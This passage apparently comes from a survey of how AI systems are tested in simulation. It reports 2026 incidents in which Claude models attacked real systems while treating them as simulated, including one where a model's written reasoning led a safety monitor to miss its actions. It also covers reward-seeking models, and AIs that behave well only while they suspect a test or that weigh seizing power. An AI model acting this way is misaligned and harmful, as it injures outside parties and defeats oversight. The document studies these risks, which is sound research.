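The scenarios also changed between the original and realistic audits, so the last column doesn't only measure how each model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in the original audits was mostly drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator when it had no person to turn to. The realistic audits were less extreme and usually offered someone to consult, so it raised the problem internally. Sonnet 4.6 refused when the harmful purpose was stated openly in the original audits, but often went along in the realistic ones, where the harm was hidden in routine work. Ahlqvist and colleagues attribute the differences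 mainly to how the models respond to these subtler situations. Isolating the effect of awareness would require keeping the temptation the same and changing only the clues that the scenario is a test.

The method also depends on the model's honest help. A model could recommend messages containing a clue that only its copies would detect, so that they could recognise the tests. Other researchers replay real conversations, which avoids some of the work of inventing a convincing user.

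### When the simulation was real

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models mistook real systems for simulated ones or made a similar mistake. In each case, the model was taking part in a cybersecurity exercise against a fictional target and had been told it had no internet access. A configuration error had left a connection open, and the model ended up attacking real systems.

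| Model | What it did | How it described the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Almost always as a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target had shut down | As a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
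| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, in four separate runs | As a real company that was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system and read someone's personal information, after trying to abandon the task | As part of the exercise, though never as a simulation |

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered the first three incidents and attributed them mainly to a false belief. According to this account, the models thought, "arguably reasonably", that everything they could reach was part of the exercise, since they had been told so in their instructions. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It now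 attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and to recklessness.

The investigation of Mythos 5 shows that the four parts of awareness can differ widely. To test whether the model could tell real systems from simulated ones, the researchers showed each piece of evidence it had received, on its own, to other copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly said so in response to only about 1 per cent.

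This comparison alone doesn't prove bias, because the model in the incident had a reason to expect a simulation and the copies did not. A person in a flight simulator rightly ignores evidence that would convince someone who saw only the view from the window that the aircraft was real. But a person with good reason to think the simulator might be a real aircraft would check before crashing it, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested its assumption that it was in a simulation.

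Other results make an innocent mistake less likely. When the researchers paused the record at different points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems, its answer was often yes around the time it committed to its plan, and much less often later. Possible harm was acknowledged in 27 per cent of answers when the question promised that the operators wouldn't read the reply, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. The model's activations also showed weak signs of unspoken doubt, but Anthropic did not consider them conclusive.

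The researchers also edited the evidence and let the model continue from there. When they strengthened the signs of a real internet just before the model committed to publishing the software, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still went ahead in about 45 per cent of runs, the same as before. Only an unmistakable statement that it had reached a live system on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by that route.

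The internal research model did run tests, and drew the wrong conclusion from them. Anthropic had first described the model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign. But when the researchers replayed the record from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs. It stopped much more readily when it had a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, which it used every time, soon after its target disappeared.

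The mistaken belief could also spread to the systems meant to catch it. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When the researchers showed it the actions and their results without the reasoning, it flagged about half.

Training may encourage models to assume they are in a simulation. Many of the environments in which Claude models learn are simulated, so the assumption is usually correct during training. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used this assumption to excuse reckless or dishonest acts, such as using a colleague's credit card because "it's a sandbox anyway". Anthropic did not find a single cause for what happened later.

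Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise to see whether newer models would do the same. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. The newer models did so only after saying that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. The results therefore can't show how often the newer models would mistake the real internet for a simulated one. Measuring that would require a simulation realistic enough for a careful model to believe it was real.

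The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given it access that time, so a configuration error can't explain every case.

Opus 4.7 responded more to limits on its access than to proof that the company was real. It had already recognised this, and it acted against the company in 69 per cent of replays without further proof and 67 per cent with it. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced this to 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those replays the model read without changing anything. An explicit message from the operator reduced it to zero. Clear limits can work even when a model is wrong about whether it is in a simulation, but they may need repeating. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per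 cent of replays when a reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns after the reminder.

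## Whether behaviour in a simulation predicts behaviour outside it

A simulated test can wrongly predict how an AI will behave in the real world even when the AI doesn't know it is in a simulation. The AI may not be changing its behaviour for the test, but the simulated world may differ from the real one in a way that matters.

The simulated world may respond wrongly to what the AI does. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured an error of this kind in world models that generate video of a robot at work. When the robot failed to grasp an object, the baseline model often showed it completing the task anyway. According to the line *DreamTrue* fitted to the results, a robot that succeeds 10 per cent of the time would appear to succeed about 18 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would appear to succeed about 91 per cent. The error therefore inflated the success rates of the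 worst robots most. *DreamTrue*'s own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, though the error was measured against a conventional physics simulator, not real robots.

A simulation can also leave out the situation in which the AI would fail. Singh and colleagues give the example of developers who vary the weather extensively in their simulated drives but never include a hidden pedestrian who appears just as the brakes respond late. Other situations may be possible in the simulation but so rare that nobody sees them. Some options exist only outside the simulation. For example, the villagers in Cannell's simbox have no computers.

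### More power after release

A system may have far more power after release than it had in the test. Suppose a company tests a trading agent with a simulated account of $10,000, and the agent trades honestly. The company then gives it $10 billion. The agent's goal in both cases is to make as much money as possible. It was honest in the test because the small account could not move prices, so trying to manipulate the market would have gained it nothing. With $10 billion, it can push up the price of a share and then sell to people who buy because the price is rising.

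The company could simulate the large account too, but it would then have to fake the market's response. It could also raise the agent's power in steps and look for a trend. This would catch an agent that gets gradually worse but miss one that cooperates for as long as people can stop it, because that agent would look the same at every step until the last. Cannell's final test, in which an agent gains power over its whole world, is meant to put that last step inside the simulation.

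An AI agent's influence also depends on how many copies of it are running. Nobody will notice if one shopping agent slightly prefers a certain supplier, but if a million copies switch to that supplier on the same morning, its competitors could go out of business. A test of one copy can't reveal this effect, however realistic the test is.

### What a test result can support

Singh and colleagues propose a way to work out how much can be concluded from a test. They first divide a sandbox into eight parts, listed below for a test of driving software in CARLA, a simulator for self-driving cars.

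| Part of the sandbox | In the driving test |
|---|---|
| System under test | The software that plans the car's route and movements |
| Environment | The maps and the models of the car's sensors |
| Boundary | The software controls a simulated car and no real one |
| Inputs that testers can vary | Scripted traffic and weather |
| Monitoring | Measurements of collisions and completed drives |
| Ways to step in | Resetting the simulation |
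| Records | Saved traces of each drive |
| Remaining risk | Whatever the test left out, such as delays in the real car's hardware |

Testers then grade the evidence on up to fifteen dimensions as absent, weak, moderate or strong. They pick out the dimensions that the claim can't do without, meaning those whose failure would be enough to invalidate it. The claim gets the lowest grade among them:

strength of the claim = min(grades of all the necessary evidence)

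In a worked example by Singh and colleagues, driving software completes nearly all its drives in CARLA, and its developers claim that it is safe on city streets. Control over the scenarios is strong, and the realism of the sensors and surroundings is moderate. Timing and transfer are both weak, because nobody has measured the timing of the real hardware or compared the simulated drives with real ones. Support for the safety claim is therefore weak, and ten million more simulated kilometres would not strengthen it. The developers would need to measure the hardware's delays and drive matching routes on real roads, to see whether the car brakes and fails to detect objects in the same places. Their existing evidence gives much stronger support to the narrower claim that the software handled the recorded simulated drives.

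The rule sets only an upper limit, so a claim may be weaker than it suggests. If a claim depends on three independent assumptions and each is 80 per cent likely, the chance that all three are true is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that strong grades everywhere would not prove a claim and that the grades are not probabilities. People also have to judge which dimensions are necessary, and a developer in a hurry might prefer a short list. The rule is mainly useful for deciding what to measure next.

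The importance of a failure of transfer also depends on the kind of claim. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, observe that a claim that a model *can* do something still holds, because the model did it in the test. A claim about how often the model does it becomes less certain, and a claim that the rate is below some limit can be false. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests and the limit is 10 per cent. If something about the tests suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25 per cent. Averaging over more tests can't reveal the problem. The only remedy is to compare behaviour in test conditions with behaviour in conditions close to real use.

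### Robots in matched simulated and real tasks

Robotics has the most direct comparisons, because researchers can test the same robot arm on the same objects in a simulator and on a real table. The software that turns camera images and instructions into movements is called a policy. Developers often need to know which of several policies is best, and real trials are slow.

In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to predict how robot policies would perform in reality, using a set of simulated tasks called SIMPLER. They adjusted the simulated arm until recorded commands moved it much as they had moved the real one, and put photographs of the real background behind it. They wanted policies that did better in the simulator to do better in reality too, but did not try to reproduce exact success rates. Over about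 1,500 trials, they found a strong correlation between simulated and real performance.

Correlation runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that simulated and real scores lie on a rising straight line, but the scores need not be equal. If every policy succeeded exactly twice as often in the simulator as in reality, the correlation would still be 1.

Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, made simulations from short videos of real rooms. They compared robot policies in six matched scenes, with 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy in each scene. The correlation between simulated and real performance averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene. On LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark that doesn't copy real scenes, nearly all the same policies succeeded between 90 and 95 per cent of the time. Some of them were good on real robots and others bad, so LIBERO scores were almost useless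 for choosing between them.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators using five policies and nine tasks, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials. The researchers changed one aspect of the tasks at a time and checked whether each simulator ranked the policies in the same order as the real trials. In this table, 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

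| Simulator | New lighting or blur | New layout | Reworded instructions | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | not available | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched their real-world ranking exactly when the instructions changed, but was no better than chance when the lighting changed, so calling a simulator "realistic" without saying for which conditions is not very informative. The real-world ranking is itself uncertain, because it rests on about 45 trials per policy for each kind of change, which leaves a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points on each success rate.

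SIMPLER's 0.40 is also much weaker than the strong correlation from 2024. The tasks and the measure differ, but the newer policies may be part of the reason. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that agreement depends on the policies tested. A simulator that ranks familiar policies correctly may misrank a new one that gets into unfamiliar situations or exploits a mistake in the simulation. This is a problem for AI safety, where the system that most needs testing is usually the newest.

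Both *PolaRiS* and *A Practical Recipe* improved agreement between simulated and real results by first giving the policies a little extra training in simulation. For REALM, the average rose from 0.70 to 0.875. Too much extra training made agreement worse again. The training helps the policy handle small visual differences, such as missing shadows, that would not be a problem on a real table. This is a reasonable fix for a robot that picks up bananas, but a doubtful one for a test of honesty, because the training might change the behaviour the testers wanted to measure.

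Results also vary with the task. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated results and 752 real trials of picking things up. Its results are less certain for opening and closing things, for which there were fewer real trials. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation was 0.96 for general tasks and 0.74 when the researchers included tasks that need precision. A robot that misses a spoon can try again, so small errors in the simulation often don't affect the outcome, but a precision task may not allow a second attempt. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations on all four tasks it tested in a learned simulator, and robots did slightly better in the simulator than in reality on three of them.

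All these studies measured whether the robot finished its task. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also measured whether it did so safely, without knocking things over or dropping them. It tested three policies in four matched settings, with 30 simulated and 30 real trials for each combination.

| What they measured | Correlation between simulated and real rates |
|---|---|
| Finished the task | 0.91 |
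| Finished the task safely | 0.88 |
| Broke a safety rule | 0.09 |

The simulator ranked the three policies correctly for finishing safely in all four settings, but its rate of safety violations barely predicted the real rate. With only twelve combinations, a standard calculation shows that the true correlation for violations could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. That whole range is still below the one for finishing the task, about 0.7 to 0.97. The real scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately, and a person judged the real trials while software judged the simulated ones.

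The same kinds of accident did happen in the simulator and on the real table. In both, one policy sometimes knocked over the object in front of a drawer before opening it. So the simulation was useful for finding out what could go wrong, but poor at predicting how often it would. A developer who had checked only the success rates would have had good reason to trust the simulator, but would have been wrong to trust it on safety.

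### A simulated shop and a real one

There are fewer such comparisons for language model agents. One rough example involves running a shop. In Vending-Bench, which the start-up Andon Labs published in early 2025, a model starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine. It orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the original tests, ending with about $2,200 on average, while a person who tried it once ended with about $840. But the model was erratic, and it finished its worst run with less than the initial $500.

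That spring, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop, called Project Vend, lost money. Employees talked the model into discounts, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. Customers in Vending-Bench could not bargain, because a formula calculated sales from factors such as the price and the day of the week. In a second phase later that year, with newer models and better tools for tracking costs, the shop mostly stopped losing money.

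The two shops used different models, stock and customers, so the difference in profits doesn't measure how inaccurate the simulation was. But the comparison does show that the simulation lacked customers who ask nicely for a discount. Such customers are common in real shops, and a model that tries to please everyone handles them badly.

### OpenAI's simulated deployments

One way to avoid inventing customers is to use real ones. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described how OpenAI forecasts a new model's behaviour from conversations that people have already had with an older one:

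1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have another model count the known kinds. The rate for each is the forecast.
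5. After release, count again in the same way in real conversations with the new model, and compare.

Only the last reply in each conversation is simulated, which makes the test hard to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified about 5 per cent of both simulated and real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9 per cent of every group of traditional tests.

The team forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. These five give an idea of the range, in cases per 100,000 replies.

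| Misbehaviour | Older model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

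Across three releases, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave, were right in 7 of the 13.

The simulation was less successful against a very simple baseline, the forecast that nothing will change. It came closer for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories, about what chance would give, and was no better overall on the team's main statistical test. Where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it came closer for 8 of 11. A method that helps mainly when rates change is still valuable, because that is when developers most need a warning, although they don't know beforehand which rates will change.

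The calculator forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and the forecast of no change would have been much closer. Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mostly to differences between the software that produced the simulated replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. When they reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release, the errors largely remained, so changes in what users asked were not the main cause. They estimate that the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without the software differences. They say they have since fixed the mismatch they suspect was mainly responsible.

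The team registered a first set of forecasts in March 2026, improved the method after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered a second set in April before any member had looked at the results. The forecasts were therefore not quite predictions made before release.

Agents are harder to simulate than chats because a new model may run a command that the old one never ran, so there is no recorded response to give it. For coding work by OpenAI's own employees, the team had another language model imitate the tools, as in ToolEmu. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. These aids raised the realism win rate from 11.6 to 49.5 per cent, where 50 would mean that the judge couldn't tell simulated from real. Realistic tools remove one known source of error, but they don't guarantee accurate forecasts.

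People outside OpenAI can use a less accurate version of the method. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data.

The main study left out business customers, software developers using OpenAI's models directly, and conversations with attached files. It also simulated only one reply, so it could miss a model that gradually talks a user into something over twenty replies. To detect most kinds of dishonesty, the graders relied on the model's written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

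The most serious gap concerns new powers. Old conversations contain what people asked of the old model with the tools it had. If the new model can spend money or run a laboratory, it will rarely have the chance to do so in those conversations. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change of this kind.

### How many clean runs rule out a rare failure

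Suppose that an AI fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and that testers run *n* independent simulations without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95 per cent confidence, the testers need enough runs to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
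|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million |

Williams and colleagues mention a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of including one such failure. If the released model has a billion conversations, about a hundred of them will include the failure.

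The formula also assumes that testers notice every failure. Williams and colleagues were more cautious when they searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their search would reliably find a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under these assumptions, finding nothing ruled out only kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000. The formula would have given a limit of 1 in 233,000.

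As with the simulated nuclear wars, more runs don't help if the simulations are unrepresentative. Let *q* be the share of real cases that belong to a kind the simulation lacks. Then

real failure rate = (1 − *q*) × rate in the simulated kinds + *q* × rate in the missing kind

If 1 in 1,000 real conversations is of a kind missing from the simulation, and the AI fails in a tenth of those, its real failure rate is at least 1 in 10,000. Yet three million simulated conversations without a failure would seem to rule out any rate above 1 in a million, which is at most a hundredth of the real rate. Unless the testers know something about the missing conversations, they have to allow for failure in all of them, so they can't promise a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 however many simulations they run.

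Testers who know which conversations could cause a failure can get by with far fewer runs. If an AI can fail only when someone asks about a certain chemical, and 1 in 1,000 conversations is about that chemical, testers can simulate only those conversations. About 3,000 clean runs would rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 in those conversations, and therefore above 1 in a million overall. Williams and colleagues suggest a version of this for future work, in which testers oversample risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling. But this works only if the collection already contains the risky conversations, and it won't contain any that depend on a tool the old model never had.

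## Whether doubt about being simulated would restrain an AI

An AI that suspects it is being tested may behave well only to pass. Several writers have proposed using that suspicion to restrain an AI after its release. Even an AI with bad values may keep behaving well if it can't rule out that it is still in a simulation where its treatment depends on what it does.

Rolf Nelson proposed using this doubt to restrain a hostile AI on an online message board in 2007. He promised that if people ever built a friendly AI, he would ask it to recreate the hostile AIs they might have built instead and put each one in a simulated world. The friendly AI would switch off any that destroyed the simulated humanity. A real hostile AI that knew of the promise could not be sure that it wasn't one of the copies. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) develops the idea and addresses the AI directly, in the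 hope that it will read the message while it is still weak.

Bostrom called the effect "anthropic capture" in *Superintelligence* (2014), and had in mind an AI with modest, easily satisfied goals. *A robust pointer to human values*, by Green, Gurkenglas and colleagues, quotes his remark that a line in the sand, backed only by a simulator who doesn't exist, "could prove a stronger restraint than a two-foot-thick solid steel door".

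### How sure the AI would have to be

Suppose that an AI has a chance to misbehave. Let *p* be its credence that it is in a test, *R* the value to it of passing, and *G* what it would gain by misbehaving if nobody is testing it. Assume that it gains nothing by misbehaving in a test, and nothing extra by behaving well outside one. Behaving well is then worth *pR* on average and misbehaving is worth (1 − *p*)*G*, so the AI complies when

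*pR* > (1 − *p*)*G*, which means *p* > *G*/(*G* + *R*)

| Stakes | *R* | *G* | Credence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving could win far more than any tester offers | 10 | 1,000 | 99 per cent |
| Equal | 10 | 10 | 50 per cent |
| Misbehaving would win little | 1,000 | 10 | 1 per cent |

Bostrom's AI with modest goals belongs in the last row. The first row covers an AI that wants as much of the universe as it can get. Such an AI would have to be almost certain that it was in a test before that possibility restrained it.

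The relevant credence is also lower than the AI's credence that it is simulated, because a simulation may have nothing to do with testing. Turchin guesses that an AI should give at least a 50 per cent chance to being in a simulation, a 10 per cent chance that such a simulation tests its behaviour, and a 10 per cent chance that such a test is about how it treats its makers. Their product is 0.5 per cent, which is too low for any row of the table. But he thinks that a very powerful AI would use no more than a millionth of its resources to look after humanity, and would lose everything if it were switched off. The credence needed is then only about one in a million. This result depends mostly on how small that share of resources is.

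In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) turns this into an explicit offer. If humanity builds a safe superintelligence and spreads through space, humanity should simulate many young AIs taking over an Earth like ours, and give ten planets in the host world to each one that leaves the humans alive and free. By accepting, an AI that wants as many paper clips as possible would lose one planet if its world is real and gain ten if it is simulated. It should accept if its credence that it is simulated is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

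An AI that spares humanity could lose more than a planet, though. If it can't turn the whole Earth into a factory, it may start expanding into space later, and Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach. Ten planets wouldn't make up for that. Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than a hundred-millionth of what the AI could reach, and suggests that our descendants could give it a ten-millionth, which would again be ten times what it lost.

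Even then, humanity gets very little from the bargain. The AI keeps the rest of the universe, and Matolcsi concedes that it might still kill a great many people during the takeover if that was the quickest way to win.

### Keeping a released AI in doubt

Saad suggests testing dangerous systems in nested simulations. An AI that escapes from the inner simulation, or earns its release, enters an outer one that it may take for the host world. If it then turns on people, the damage stays inside the outer simulation. The testers would also reward or punish it after an unpredictable delay, so even an AI that had really been released would not know whether a reward or punishment was still to come. Turchin would choose the number of levels at random and make the last several about equally realistic. An AI built in China could then wonder whether it was an American AI in a simulated China.

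The delay has to be unpredictable because an AI that knew the verdict always came within thirty days would feel free on the thirty-first. Even an unpredictable delay gradually loses its force. Suppose that the AI starts out 99 per cent sure that it is still in a test, and that in a test the verdict has a 1 per cent chance of arriving on any given day. After *t* days without a verdict, its odds are

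*p*/(1 − *p*) = 99 × 0.99ᵗ

The AI's credence that it is simulated falls to about 72 per cent after one year and 6 per cent after two. With equal stakes, it would stop complying after about fifteen months. Testers could use longer delays, but they would have to keep the outer simulation running and convincing throughout. Meanwhile, a powerful AI would be looking for features of the real world that take too much computation to fake.

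Matolcsi's answer is to make the AI commit before it is clever enough to work out whether its world is real. To earn its planets, it must by then have changed its own code so that it will never harm the humans. An AI that investigates first fails the test. If the AI later becomes sure that nobody is simulating it, the restriction will already be in place. This works only if the AI can reliably bind itself and its successors, and Matolcsi admits that it would basically have to solve the alignment problem to do so.

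### Who would run the simulations

If an AI reasons as in the simulation argument, it sets its credence by counting. With *N* simulated occasions for every real one that looks the same, *p* is *N*/(*N* + 1), and the rule becomes

*N* > *G*/*R*

With the stakes in the table's first row, developers would need more than 100 simulated occasions for each real one. They may be able to reach this ratio for rare and dramatic situations, since they can simulate thousands of chances to escape for every real one. In ordinary use after release, however, real conversations usually far outnumber tests.

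Deterring AIs that nobody has encountered yet would take far more simulations. Turchin and colleagues guessed that Nelson's plan would need trillions, because it would have to create doubt in every hostile AI that could arise.

Nobody can run those simulations now, so the AI would have to believe a promise about the distant future. Commenters on Matolcsi's post doubted that such a promise could bind anyone, because descendants who had survived would gain nothing by keeping it. Wei Dai compared it to a child's vow to spend an adult income on comic books. Matolcsi still thinks a few people would keep their word, and a few might be enough if each controlled a small share of a very large universe.

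Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, pointed out that a victorious AI could also run simulations and let the young AIs in them do as they pleased, which would reassure its own younger self. Suppose humanity wins in one world out of 100, an AI wins in the other 99, and every winner runs a million simulations. A young AI should then be only about 1 per cent confident that humans are running its world, and the humans would have to offer it more than 99 planets instead of ten. Bushnaq concluded that simulations can't get humanity a better bargain than its chance of winning justifies. Matolcsi had considered a similar counter-strategy in the post and didn't know how to reason about it.

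### Whether the AI would want the reward

Turchin reports an objection from Donald Hobson that an AI might care only about the real world. Nothing such an AI did in a simulation would matter to it, so it would act as if it were in the real world. In the rule, *R* is then zero, and no credence in being simulated is high enough to restrain it. The AI would also be indifferent to a threat to switch off the simulation.

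A reward in the host world avoids the problem, which is why Matolcsi offers real planets. Turchin also points out that developers usually test an AI before they release it. An AI that wants to affect the real world therefore has a reason to pass the test, even if it intends to misbehave after its release.

Green and colleagues go to the opposite extreme with their Universal Alignment Test. They would build an AI whose only goal is for an AI with goals like its own to control the world one level up, where its simulators live. If there is no such world, it would not care what happens. *G* is then zero, so any credence above zero that it is simulated is enough to restrain it.

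This removes one difficulty but creates others. In an early version, the AI's only goal was to exist in the world above, which would have made it easy to bribe. A hostile AI in that world could promise to run a copy of it if it filled our universe with paper clips. Green and colleagues therefore changed the goal to full control of a universe at least as big as ours appears to be, so that a briber would have to give up about as much as it gained, though they aren't certain that this works. They also have no mathematical definition of "one level up", and nobody knows how to give a neural network an exactly specified goal. One of them wrote in the group's chat that they really hoped someone would come up with a better plan.

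### Guessing what the simulators want

The AI must also guess correctly what earns the reward. Hanson advised people who might be simulated to be entertaining and live for today, and an AI that followed this advice could be dangerous.

Green and colleagues argue that the AI should serve the people who appear to have made it. Its simulators may be deciding whether to build an AI of this design in their own world. If they see it ignore its apparent makers and pursue what it thinks its simulators want, they can expect it to treat them the same way and serve whoever might be simulating *their* world. They would therefore want to build it only if it was loyal to its apparent makers. The argument works for simulators who are testing AI designs for their own use, but not for historians or game players.

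In *A testable framework for AI alignment*, Habdank (2026) proposes training an AI in a worldview, called Simulation Theology, that specifies the simulators' purpose. In this worldview, our universe is a training run in which an all-seeing optimiser uses human lives to train a network for work in the host world, much as engineers train robots in simulation. The AI has no part in that work and ceases to exist when the run ends, so anything that makes humanity less useful to the optimiser endangers the AI. Controlling people also makes them less useful, because it spoils the training data.

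Habdank's rule is that a harmful plan is irrational when *pqL* > *G*. Here *p* is the AI's credence in the worldview, *q* the chance that the plan provokes the optimiser to intervene or end the run, and *L* the value the AI places on the run continuing. If *p* is 1 per cent and *q* is 50 per cent, the plan is irrational only if *L* is more than 200 times *G*. Habdank argues that the AI should do no harm because it can't know how much the optimiser tolerates. But on this account, as Habdank accepts, the run has survived every war in human history. A calculating AI might take that as evidence that *q* is small for anything short of a catastrophe.

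Habdank also wants developers to tell the AI honestly that they constructed the worldview, though this may lower *p*. Because somebody might claim to speak for the optimiser, the worldview includes a rule that no message from the optimiser can authorise an action the AI would not otherwise take.

### What developers have tried on actual models

Nobody has yet trained a model on Simulation Theology. Habdank proposes comparing it with eight alternatives, including an all-seeing observer who imposes no consequences, an equally elaborate cosmology that has no bearing on safety, and the same commitments stated as plain rules. If the plain rules worked as well, Habdank would prefer them. Developers could run a first version of this comparison cheaply by putting each text into a model's instructions.

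The closest experiment so far concerns judges that models already know about. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues took models from different stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The two copies behaved much alike at an early stage of training, but at a late stage the model's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

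This supports two of the premises for that model: developers can teach it a belief about what an unseen judge wants, and it will act on that belief. But real graders had shaped this model throughout its training, whereas a hypothetical simulator has never rewarded anything. And the experiment varied what the judge wanted, not how likely the model thought it was that a judge existed.

The same sensitivity makes a model easy to mislead. A user asked a late version for a random odd number, and what looked like stray data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that outsiders might use "remote incentives" to sway reward-seeking AIs without breaking into the developer's systems.

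Evidence from models that think they are in a simulation is mixed. Habdank cites stress tests in which Claude misbehaved less when it said it was being tested than when it said the situation was real. In the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, however, Claude Mythos 5 treated the supposed simulation as a reason to be reckless. It apparently assumed that actions in a simulation have no consequences, and doubt of that kind makes an AI more dangerous. The proposals depend on the AI believing that, if it is in a simulation, someone is judging its behavior.

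### Restraint without good values

An AI that complies because it thinks it may be in a simulation can look the same as one that cares about people. Suppose two AIs pass every test, but one would seize power if its credence that it was being tested fell from 99.5 to 98 per cent. Their test results would be the same. Encouraging this doubt therefore makes tests less informative, because the belief that restrains the AI after release also helps it pass tests before release.

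Restraint may still be useful, just as guards and locks are useful even though they reveal nothing about a prisoner's character. Habdank presents the worldview as an addition to monitoring and other controls, not a replacement for them. Doubt also interferes less with testing when the tests are very realistic. An AI that can't tell tests from real use thinks it equally likely in both that it is being simulated, so if it would misbehave after release, it will probably misbehave in the tests too, where developers can see it. If it behaves well in the tests, it should behave well after release as long as that estimate and the stakes stay the same.

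However, the stakes tend to change when an AI behaves well. An AI that is 60 per cent sure it is in a test, and values passing at 10, will comply as long as misbehaving would gain it less than 15 if the situation is real. If the developers then put it in charge of something worth 1,000 to it because of its clean record, the same doubt will no longer restrain it.

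## The moral cost and the risks of running simulated worlds

A simulated war may be a useful experiment for the people running it and a real disaster for the people inside it. Which it is depends on the inhabitants' moral status, meaning whether they matter for their own sake. The argument that simulators can wrong their inhabitants has four premises:

1. A computed mind can be conscious, which means that there is something it is like to be that mind.
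2. The inhabitants of the simulation in question are conscious.
3. The simulators harm them, by making them suffer, deceiving them or switching them off.
4. What the simulators gain does not justify the harm.

### Whether a computed mind can be conscious

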